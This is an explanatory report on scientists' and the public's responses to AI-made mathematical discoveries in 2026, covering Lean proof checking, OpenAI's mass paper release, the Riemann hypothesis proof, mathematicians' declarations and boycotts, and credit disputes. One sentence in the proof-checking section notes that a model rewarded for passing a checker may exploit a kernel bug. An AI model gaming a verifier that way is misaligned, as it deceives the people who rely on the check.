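# How scientists and the public react to discoveries made by AI

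## What is automated discovery, and how does a scientific community accept a result?

As of late 2026, AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and biologists use Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by its models, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London on his blog Xena. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the rival company Anthropic, released a proof, made with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

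Automated discovery is the production of a new scientific result in which a machine does a large part of the work that used to need an expert. People may still do a good deal of the work. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports, citing Quanta Magazine, that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, while most of the results in OpenAI's October release came from a single prompt. Both count as automated discovery, though people did far more of the work in the first.

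Companies now run their models as AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, using tools, alone or with other agents. A single prompt can therefore start a very long piece of work. In mathematics, an agent might write part of a proof, run a program that checks it, read the error messages and try again, thousands of times.

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) reports that reactions to the October release ranged from excitement to frustration. Some of the frustration is the ordinary criticism that every new result meets, such as complaints about a gap in a proof or a missing reference. The word "backlash" is better kept for opposition that is public, organised or involves sacrifice, such as declarations, boycotts and refusals to use a tool. Both criticism and backlash are easier to understand with some idea of how mathematicians come to accept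 a theorem, a process that has lately involved computers.

### How a computer checks a proof

A formal proof is written in a language that lets a computer check every step. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes checking proofs down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Published proofs skip most of those steps because expert readers can fill them in. There are far too many to write out by hand in practice, so people use software.

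Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant, is the most popular software of this kind among mathematicians (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). To write a formal proof, a mathematician first writes the definitions and the theorem statement in Lean, reusing what already exists in Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics. The mathematician then writes the proof, which Lean expands into elementary logical steps. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, checks each step against fixed rules. If any step fails, Lean reports an error and rejects the proof.

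The kernel cannot test whether the formal statement says what its author meant. For example, it is famously hard to prove that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. But if the author has defined "prime" somewhere in the code as "whole number greater than zero", the proof is trivial (4 is 1 plus 3, 6 is 1 plus 5, and so on) and the kernel will pass it. The formal theorem is true, but it is not the one the author meant to prove. Somebody who knows the subject still has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, and confirm that they match the intended mathematics.

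Buzzard's Xena post lists four questions to ask about any Lean code that an AI has written. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it rely on a bug in the kernel? Kernel bugs are a real worry because Lean has had at least one bug that undermined its soundness, and an AI model rewarded for getting proofs past a checker may well find another. A program called comparator helps with the last two questions, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement matches the informal one.

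Fewer than half of the papers in OpenAI's release came with any Lean code. Three papers without code have since been retracted because of a sign error, which is at least consistent with the idea that formal checking catches mistakes. But of 290 theorems that did have code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, according to Buzzard, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on the social network Mathstodon. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, while its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. Buzzard adds that OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who sees Lean code beside a paper can still easily conclude that Lean has checked the paper.

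The Riemann hypothesis was simpler in this respect, because Mathlib already contained a statement of it and nobody had to trust Anthropic's wording. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line in the complex plane. If he was right, mathematicians have the best possible control over how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). On 21 November, one day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities reported that two separate tools had matched Alpöge's theorem to Mathlib's statement, and that the kernel and several independently written checkers had passed the proof. They declared "full confidence" in it (quoted in Slashdot, 2026, *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities*). Their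 certificate covers the hypothesis as Mathlib states it, but Alpöge had announced a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions.

### From announcement to textbook

Scientists usually announce a result, check it, publish it and finally teach it. As they do, they also settle who found it and what it draws from earlier work. The Riemann proof has gone through these stages in an unusual order.

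Mathematicians normally announce a result by posting a paper. Alpöge instead posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks 17 million lines is probably more Lean than humans have ever written.

By chance, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis on the same day, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months, and Vakil released it a year earlier than he had planned. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had written to him about problems they had found in the argument with the help of AI models. The AI's proof, by contrast, passed a full formal check within a day. Laboratory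 sciences have no equivalent of Lean, so scientists check a result by repeating an experiment or comparing a prediction with a measurement, which usually takes longer than a day.

Priority is recognition for reaching a result first, and attribution is naming the earlier people and works the result depends on. A discoverer can have undisputed priority and still be careless about attribution, which is easy when a machine proof is very long. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that Alpöge's argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Nobody has yet worked through the proof's 17 million lines to identify whose work it uses.

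The next step is publication in a journal, which sends the paper to referees and prints it under its authors' names. The authors take the credit and are responsible for any errors. Journals' rules on authorship determine whether an AI system can be listed as an author. This process has hardly begun for the Riemann proof. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported that, as of 25 November, the proof still lacked a full mathematical exposition and recognition from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for solving the problem. The institute has long required publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance among mathematicians before it considers an award.

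Teaching comes last, since a lecturer must be able to explain the argument. The mathematician Terence Tao compared three AI-assisted results that came out on 20 November by how "digested" they were, and ranked the Riemann proof, which exists only in Lean, as the least digested. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling its ideas will take years. Usually a few experts understand a proof and the rest of the field takes their word for it, but here the field has good reason to believe the theorem even though no expert can yet explain its proof.

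### Recognition, resistance and territory

Scientists, including many who care little for money, care a great deal about being first. The sociologist Robert K. Merton tried to explain this in "Priorities in Scientific Discovery" (1957). He argued that science as an institution exists to extend certified knowledge, so it prizes originality above all. But once a scientist publishes a finding, anyone may use it, and the scientist's only remaining property in it is recognition by others. In *The reward system of science*, a later restatement of Merton's theory, science rewards those who live up to the norms that make this work: universalism, communism (meaning common ownership of findings), disinterestedness and organised scepticism.

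On this account, someone who loses priority loses nearly everything the work could have brought them. Merton's best-known case is the quarrel between Newton and Leibniz over who invented calculus first, in which Newton, as president of the Royal Society, packed the committee that judged between them. Merton also noticed that bystanders with nothing to gain joined such fights, often arguing more heatedly than the rivals themselves. He took this as a sign that they saw a moral rule at stake, that credit should go where it is due.

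Being beaten to a result does not always lead to a dispute. In September 2026 an Anthropic model completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a task on which Buzzard had been leading his own project. Xena's *FLT* (2026), his response, says in its full title that Anthropic had beaten him to it, and congratulates the company. He was formalizing a more modern proof than the one the model used, so some of his project was still worth doing. Anthropic also had not taken anything from him, whereas the bitter cases in Merton's history tend to be those in which one side suspects the other of using its work.

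Scientists may also refuse to accept a finding. In "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery" (1961), Bernard Barber noted that resistance from inside science had not received the scrutiny given to religious and ideological resistance. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg counted 173 citations of Barber's paper in his 2004 letter *resistance to scientific discovery*. Gregor Mendel is the standard example of such resistance. He published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. The laws clashed with the prevailing view of heredity, botanists had little taste for mathematics, and Mendel was an obscure monk. His story gives enthusiasts for a new method less support than they suppose, because scientists also resist wrong claims, and there are many more of those.

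The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). It refers to the way scientists attribute chosen characteristics to science to distinguish it from other activities, often to gain authority or money. His longest example is John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for public support of science in Victorian England. Tyndall described science as empirical and practically useful when his rivals were clergymen, but as theoretical and a form of high culture that needed no practical justification when they were engineers, who could claim credit for the steam engine and the telegraph.

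Mathematicians who now say that real mathematics is understanding, and that a list of true theorems is something less, are also doing boundary work, though they may still be right. Gieryn said Tyndall was not being disingenuous, because science is both practical and theoretical, and Tyndall emphasized whichever side suited the occasion. The mathematicians' case would be much stronger with evidence that they valued understanding as much before machines could prove theorems.

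Andrew Abbott argues in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions compete for jurisdiction, the accepted right to deal with a certain kind of problem. He says they differ from other occupations in having abstract knowledge, which lets them redefine problems and claim new ones. A review of the book, also titled *The system of professions*, gives the example of psychotherapists, who took over work that had belonged to the clergy. The reviewer cautions that Abbott's model can indicate where a contest will break out, but not who will win it. *The professions as an object of study* (2008) describes how professional bodies use lobbying and public relations to try to keep certain tasks for their members.

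The theory only partly fits AI in science, because an AI company is not a profession and the two sides overlap. Alpöge, for example, is a trained number theorist who works for Anthropic.

### Four objections that are often run together

On the day of the Riemann announcement, a group of mathematicians published the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). It is backlash in the sense above, since it publicly urges mathematicians to free their research from AI models and the companies that own them. The association says that nobody can be certain the proof is correct, that no human being can claim responsibility for it, that it builds on a century of human work without advancing understanding in the same way, and that AI companies are gathering dangerous power. A reader may accept some of these claims and reject others, because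 evidence for one mostly doesn't help in judging the others.

Whether a result is wrong is the easiest question to settle. The relevant evidence is the answers to Buzzard's four questions for a formal proof, and replication for a laboratory finding. The association published its doubt about correctness before the Lean community had reported. That doubt now has very little support, because an error would have to get past several checkers that different people wrote separately.

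A correct result may still be credited to the wrong people. The evidence for who deserves credit includes dated drafts, records of what people asked the model and what it answered, the papers that the argument depends on, and any unpublished work that the model or its operators had seen. Companies often hold these records. The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations, another famous problem on which people were already working, is largely about credit, and Lean code could not resolve it.

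The complaint that a result has little value without understanding is harder to settle, since it is partly about what mathematics is for. The association holds that the Riemann hypothesis mattered because it guided the growth of large areas of mathematics. Hales gives more weight to the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilization. Even pure mathematicians have some reason to agree with Hales, because they have published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis. Those theorems now hold without the assumption, whether or not anyone understands why the hypothesis is true. The objection will be much weaker if people extract new ideas from the 17 million lines of code and use them to prove other things, but if the code is still unread in ten years, the association will have been right about this proof.

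The last objection is that outsiders gain control over the field and its jobs, which would be a concern even if every AI result were correct, properly credited and well explained. The evidence so far is mixed. Alpöge wrote that the timing of the announcement was "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership, so a company had some say in when mathematicians learned of the most important theorem in years. But people outside the company checked that theorem with public tools that no AI company controls. Taylor offers instructions that let any mathematician verify a paper in Lean, but they require a paid subscription to a leading AI model. Better evidence would be the number of academic posts, the price of access to the strongest models, and a record of who chooses the problems AI works on.

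## How did mathematicians respond when AI began to solve famous problems?

In October 2025 it was still easy to laugh at news of AI breakthroughs in mathematics. Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company's model GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems that had been open for decades. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester tracks them on a website. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" only means that Bloom doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had searched the literature and found published solutions that he had missed. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing, and Weil deleted the post.

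The dispute was over credit, because the solutions were correct but other people had found them first. Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it is much less than Weil had announced, so mathematicians had good reason to distrust the next announcement.

Opinion had already begun to shift, though. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) puts the turning point in July 2025, when several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Mathematicians who had dismissed the models as too error-prone started to experiment with them. The mathematician Daniel Litt later said in Science Friday's radio segment *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?* that he knew of about three Erdős problems that AI had solved on its own, six or seven that people had solved with its help, and some for which it had found the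 answer in the literature. He was mostly excited that AI might help with more interesting questions.

According to Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Ken Ono took leave from his endowed chair at the University of Virginia to become the founding mathematician of Axiom Math, an AI start-up. He had asked himself whether writing 20 more papers for readers in his own field was the best he could do for science.

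### The Leiden Declaration

The first organised response began before most of the results that people now argue about. In September 2025, about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met for a week at the Lorentz Center in Leiden to discuss the mechanization of mathematics. At the end of the week, 16 of them began drafting a declaration, one participant recalls in Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*. They spent eight months on it, taking comments from other mathematicians, and published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) on 2 June.

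The drafters list five values of mathematical research and five threats to them.

| Value | Threat |
|---|---|
| Proofs give the highest degree of certainty and explain why a result is true | AI produces plausible but unreliable arguments that reviewers struggle to tell from real proofs |
| Named authors take credit for results and responsibility for errors | Models often fail to cite the work they draw on, and developers have exploited or broken licences and copyright to train them |
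| Anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment | Employers and funders may reward AI use for its own sake, which hurts people who lack the tools or refuse them |
| Mathematicians judge work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance | Companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper |
| Mathematicians choose their own questions and build up understanding as they work | Researchers may choose questions because AI can handle them, and the field may lose understanding for good |

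Most of the requests are to individual mathematicians. They should disclose their use of AI in a separate section of each paper, accept full responsibility for correctness, and never credit a machine as an author. They should also search for the earlier work behind an AI result, and say in print if they cannot trace it. The drafters do not ask anyone to give up AI, but they do ask mathematicians to consider whether to use it at all.

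The drafters want mathematical societies and funders to write rules for publishing and reviewing, insist on peer review, stop publishers from handing over papers as training data without the authors' consent, and find lawyers for academics who negotiate with companies. They also tell societies to prepare for major results claimed "using unconventional means", which turned out to be good advice. They want governments to regulate the AI industry, pay for public computing, and consult experts rather than rely on press releases.

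The declaration's requests to companies are its least specific. The drafters ask that any collaboration meet the standards mathematicians expect of each other, and that employees be free to speak openly about company policy. They concede that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions, so the declaration could considerably change how academics behave but have little effect on OpenAI.

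The International Mathematical Union, the federation of national societies that awards the Fields Medal, endorsed the text, and 2,616 people had signed it by 19 June. The drafters noted that it described the technology as of May 2026. Their warning about hype fit the Erdős episode well, but over the summer the models began to do what the companies said they could.

### The summer of 2026

The organisers of the Caltech Mathathon (2026), a student competition, listed some of the season's results on their website. A disproof of Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart came on 20 May. The first explicit example of a "non-sofic" group, which algebraists had sought for 27 years, followed on 1 August. The organisers marked a third result, on the geometry of the six-dimensional sphere, as unverified.

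In July, days before the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia, Anthropic's Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when one polynomial formula can undo another. The counterexample fitted in a tweet. In *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, Howlett describes a tense audience at Terence Tao's lecture on mathematics in the age of AI, given at the congress on 24 July. Tao, probably the best-known living mathematician, told them that AI had created "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". He said mathematicians should ask why they do mathematics at all before working out what people would do in future.

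Some people at the AI companies were modest about their results. Noam Brown of OpenAI, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, wrote, "We still haven't solved math." Brown said that the company's model was not posing interesting new conjectures or building new branches of mathematics, and that it had tried other major problems without success. Those apparently included some of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

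### Navier–Stokes and the Fields medallists

On 8 September OpenAI announced that its models had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and a dispute over credit began immediately. Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities on planet earth". Two days later Ono spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reports that he told them they might be graduating into a profession that would not exist, and that they needed to brace themselves. The audience was angry and interrupted every slide with questions. Ono's warning resembled Aaronson's, but Ono worked for a company that was helping to bring the change about.

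The next day 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published their own declaration, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists argue that solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and eventually put in a textbook. They say AI companies treat these problems as benchmarks and rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or citations of earlier work. The medallists fear that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground". They accept that AI could also speed up genuine understanding, and say the outcome will largely depend on the people who control it.

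Tao's signature drew attention because he had been an optimist about AI. He had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI only a few months before. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that on 9 September Tao looked back with mixed feelings on "that infamous advertisement" and complained that companies were racing to build powerful autonomous AI regardless of its value to society. He continued to run a nonprofit devoted to AI in research and did not turn against the technology itself. Peter Scholze, another of the 25, went further and decided to do his own work without AI.

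The Leiden drafters and the medallists both worry about missing citations, rushed announcements and lost understanding, and both think other professions will face the same problems. But the Leiden drafters consulted widely on their declaration for eight months, while the medallists discussed theirs among themselves for about a week. Tao called the lack of consultation unfortunate and said the situation was too urgent to wait.

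The medallists also sound more alarmed. They see a "general threat to intellectual work", while the Leiden drafters say that AI "may already have initiated a significant chapter" in the history of mathematics. But the Leiden text is politically bolder. Its drafters call for regulation, accuse AI developers of violating copyright, and bring up warfare and mass surveillance, none of which the medallists mention.

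The medallists also propose no rules. They don't specify in their declaration whether mathematicians should disclose the use of ChatGPT in a paper, or what a company would have to do to comply. More than 7,000 people had signed within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), posted on a blog where mathematicians debate AI. The lack of rules may have made it easier to sign, but the fame of the first 25 signatories and the timing, three days after Navier–Stokes, probably helped more.

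Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, disagreed, writing on the same blog that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He accepted that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but pointed out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, for instance when computers first helped with proofs. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, published his reasons for not signing.

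### Refusing the tools

The Association for Human Mathematics began at almost the same time, though its founders had started planning it before the Navier–Stokes announcement. In its founding notice, the association said it aimed to protect mathematics and mathematicians "from the jaws of AI companies" (Association for Human Mathematics, 2026). It set up working groups on teaching, hiring and journal policy.

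Members of the Association for Human Mathematics sign two public commitments, quoted in full on its *Members* page. They will not provide commercial AI companies with "technical labor, mathematical knowledge, consultation, or publicity", and they will not publish AI-generated mathematical texts. They may also join an AI-free caucus, whose members do not prompt AI tools to find proofs, explore examples or pose research questions.

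Keeping these pledges requires sacrifices that signing a declaration does not. Members give up consulting fees, and those in the caucus may watch colleagues publish faster. The page listed 808 members in early October, 532 of them in the caucus. By 21 October there were 1,008 members, 654 of them in the caucus, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Pourquoi 1 008 mathématiciens refusent l'IA d'OpenAI* (2026). Roughly two thirds of the members had given up AI in their research. But the association was still much smaller than the group of 7,000 who signed the medallists' declaration, and many mathematicians who dislike how AI companies behave probably still want to use their models.

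### The Mathathon

Students at Caltech had the same quarrel. In August Caiman Moreno-Earle, a 19-year-old undergraduate, suggested that he and some friends lock themselves in a basement with an AI for 40 hours and try to solve open problems. According to *Transformation*, a weekly column in Quanta Magazine, they asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting an offer of about $50,000. Anthropic agreed to the full amount, and OpenAI matched it. The idea grew into the Mathathon, in which a hundred teams would use AI to work on open problems. The students planned for the teams to defend their results before leading mathematicians, who would judge how well the teams understood those results.

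Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, drafted a letter asking the organisers of the Mathathon to suspend the event. In *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, Chu (2026) argued that AI companies saw research mathematics as an advertising opportunity. She wrote that teams would produce results in a weekend and other mathematicians would spend weeks or months checking them without pay or credit. She also accused AI companies of research misconduct in how they had announced earlier results. Brian Zhao, one of the organisers, later said that about 2,000 mathematicians had signed the letter and about 2,000 people had applied to compete or judge.

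The two sides settled the matter within weeks. Tao and Sergei Gukov, a Caltech professor, got them talking, and Tao found less disagreement than the press had suggested. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, proposed that the teams look for new proofs of old theorems. That way nobody could scoop a colleague, and a team would succeed by making something easier to understand. Zhao's list of candidates included a proof of more than 250 pages that fills an entire 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*.

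Meanwhile OpenAI had abruptly dropped its sponsorship, and Anthropic and the organisers agreed to part ways. Tao's nonprofit, the Society for Artificial Intelligence Research, and the trading firm XTX Markets took over the funding and logistics. The joint statement came out on 28 September and set the event for mid-November. Under the new plan, some teams would spend two months after the event revising their work with mentors.

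The compromise met the objections about scooping, unpaid checking and corporate publicity without anyone having to decide whether AI is good for mathematics. A similar compromise would be harder to reach with an AI company, because the students could easily change the goal of their competition, while OpenAI and Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep solving famous problems.

### What OpenAI changed

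On 21 September, OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind the Navier–Stokes result had also solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it did not yet show the solutions. By then it had asked some mathematicians to form an external advisory board. They chose to set up an independent group instead, called AGMAI, which has nine unpaid members, including Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten.

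*Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) says that the original impetus for the group was OpenAI's response to the medallists' vague declaration. Martin Hairer had signed the declaration, though Gowers, a fellow member of the group, had not. Hairer complained of "a torrent of misinformation" about the group and stressed that, apart from confidentiality requirements, its members had signed nothing restricting what they could say in public. Read literally, the Association for Human Mathematics' pledge against consultation would still seem to rule out even unpaid advice to OpenAI.

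More than 600 mathematicians answered AGMAI's survey. The group's advice, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), came out on 29 September and began by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. The members evidently doubted that companies would stop, because they also advised them on how to release the results.

If somebody fully understands a proof, that person should write it up, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians always have. For proofs that nobody yet understands, the group asked the company to do the following:

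- search the literature and cite related ideas, even if the model found them independently;
- write the proof as a readable paper, and formalize it as far as possible;
- deposit the papers in a repository that no AI company controls;
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, and the time and cost of each result;
- explain how it chose the problems, and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve;
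- pay for the work of understanding the results, while existing nonprofits decide who gets the money.

OpenAI released its papers a week later, on 6 October, and followed part of this advice. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, it credited the group's recommendations, published Lean code for many of the proofs, and promised to fund workshops and conferences on major AI results. But it put the papers in its own repository on GitHub, a site for sharing code, while it looked into community-hosted alternatives. It published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results, and promised better citations and exposition in future releases. It rejected the opening request, arguing that it had to keep testing its internal models on mathematics to develop better tools for scientists.

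OpenAI's disclosure of how often its model failed was among its most useful, because without it a reader could easily think the model solved every problem it was given. The model tried about 4,000 problems, and the 722 resulting papers fell into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That is about 234 full solutions, or roughly 6% of the problems the model tried. Mathematicians would be delighted with that rate on problems this difficult, especially as each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly to cost $100 to $1,000.

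In under a month, the mathematicians had changed how OpenAI published its results but had not persuaded it to stop. The Association for Human Mathematics thought this was much too little. Its *Statements* (2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. It also accused the company of ignoring the advisory group's central premise. OpenAI had indeed ignored the group's first request, but the association left out that the group had also asked companies to release any significant results they already had as soon as possible.

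### More than a hundred reactions

The hosts of the blog Proofs and Prompts invited mathematicians to send in their gut feelings about the release, and collected the replies from 8 October in *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Contributors gave their names but not their affiliations or career stages. Because they selected themselves, people with strong feelings and time to write are probably overrepresented. The collection is therefore better evidence of what mathematicians felt than of how common each reaction was.

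Several mathematicians were amazed. Tim Santens had considered one of the results, a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems used a favourite trick of his, which he had used in a paper with Sabine Braun. He called the solutions deeply creative. Sauer concluded that his colleagues should "radically expand" their idea of what a mathematician does, because retreating to whatever still seems human would leave them with less and less.

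Xiaolei Wu, a group theorist, woke up on the last day of a national holiday in China to many messages containing the same file, which listed almost all the major open problems in his field as solved. He had tried many times to solve one of them with ChatGPT, and had expected this to happen about a year later. People on his social media feeds were still saying that the problems solved in their own fields hadn't been important, but Wu felt he was already past that stage.

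Others were sad or worried. Nicholas Williams saw the end of an era in which solving problems set mathematicians apart, though he noted that they also have to decide which conjectures are good. Henry Bradford was no longer sure that bright young people would have enough reason to put in the years of effort it takes before someone can contribute to mathematics.

Henry Wilton was the angriest of them. He cared about more than a dozen of the problems on the list, and described open problems as a resource that mathematicians had built up over decades or centuries and that OpenAI was now using up for money. He also objected that the company named no authors, did not submit to journals, and had trained its models on papers that mathematicians had made freely available. The company could easily address some of his complaints, for example by submitting to journals. But following every recommendation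 would not have reduced the loss of open problems.

The same blog published more considered pieces over the following weeks. In *Free Inquiry in Mathematics*, Sinclair (2026) argued that anyone should be free to pursue a question, with a machine if they like, without permission from a company or from "a mandarin class of caretakers". He wrote that expert judgement may guide other people but does not give professional mathematicians ownership of the field. This is uncomfortable for critics of the AI companies, since amateurs with a chatbot also gain from the change.

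In *Slow Maths* (2026), Isabelle Gallagher, head of the French Mathematical Society, compared the use of AI in research to doping in sport. Much of the essay is about what mathematicians did before AI. They made heroes of colleagues for technical prowess and long publication lists, gave ever larger prizes to a few people, and felt flattered when a foundation offered money for solving famous problems. If she is right, the profession had for years rewarded proving theorems over understanding, and the AI companies entered a contest that mathematicians had set up.

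Other mathematicians preferred to work with industry. On 22 and 23 October, just after the Association for Human Mathematics passed 1,000 members, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) calls for lasting partnerships with industry, guided by mathematicians, which is almost the opposite of the association's pledge. The participants also want departments to change how they hire and reward people, and to give credit for work such as building libraries of formal proofs. They admit that these changes will mean more work for faculty, at least for a while.

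### After the Riemann hypothesis

Hardly anyone expected the Riemann proof in November. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, said that forecasters were still predicting it for 2035 a week earlier (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). At a dinner the night before the announcement, someone asked Aaronson whether a proof would take several more years, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) bet that the proof would stand, partly because no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed a retraction.

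The mathematician Kit Yates compared the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and which experts first took for a mistake and later admired. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Yates predicts that people will remember November 2026 as the time they realised AI had overtaken humans in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking. The comparison fits the initial shock better than what followed, because Go players could study Move 37 the same evening, while nobody can yet read the Riemann proof.

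Anthropic's own mathematician, Levent Alpöge, agreed with the critics on that point. He had tried to produce a prose version and called the result an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's. Williams remarks that this would have been huge news on any other day.

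Some of the alarm had little to do with mathematics as a profession. Yudkowsky argued that methods able to prove the Riemann hypothesis should also work for anything else a computer can test, including building better AI. The Association for Human Mathematics called for democratic oversight of AI companies and said the companies used such milestones as publicity for the superintelligence they hoped to build. Forty-two mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, the British national academy of sciences, have also signed a letter about the danger AI poses to humanity, but it should not count as evidence of how mathematicians feel about machine-made proofs.

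The Clay Institute, meanwhile, has to decide about the million dollars. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules of the prize date from "a pre-AI era" and that discussions were continuing, as reported on 4 December in Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*

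## Who gets the credit when an AI finishes a problem that people were working on?

The Clay Institute also has to decide about the Navier–Stokes problem, which raises the question of how to credit people who were already working on it. That question mostly didn't arise with the Riemann hypothesis. When OpenAI announced its solution on 8 September 2026, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working towards one for about a year, partly with OpenAI's software. They had published their latest results about 12 hours before the announcement.

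The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. Write u for the fluid's velocity at each point, p for its pressure, ν for its viscosity (internal friction) and f for any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. Then

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0.

The left side is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The condition ∇·u = 0 means that the parcel keeps its volume. The question is whether motion that starts out smooth must stay smooth, or whether the speed somewhere can grow without limit in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blow-up, or singularity. Real fluids consist of molecules and never move infinitely fast, so a blow-up means that the equations have stopped describing the fluid. Researchers often also study the case ν = 0, known as the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction.

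### Why the prize allows an outside force

Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the problem. He wanted to give solvers some leeway while keeping what is essential to the problem, so a solver can win by proving any one of four statements. Under statements A and B, a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, either in unbounded space (A) or in a box where fluid that leaves through one wall comes back through the opposite one (B). Under C and D, a flow can break down in those same two settings, and the solver may apply a smooth force.

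Allowing a smooth force does not make the problem trivial, because the force and all its rates of change must stay finite. Anybody can write down a velocity that blows up, put it into the equation and calculate the force that would produce it, but that force will almost always blow up too. For the force to stay smooth, the huge terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity must cancel almost exactly, so that the fluid's own motion causes the breakdown. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a solution in which a vortex spirals inward and stretches out, speeding up as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite. A blow-up without any force would be a stronger result, since zero is also a smooth force.

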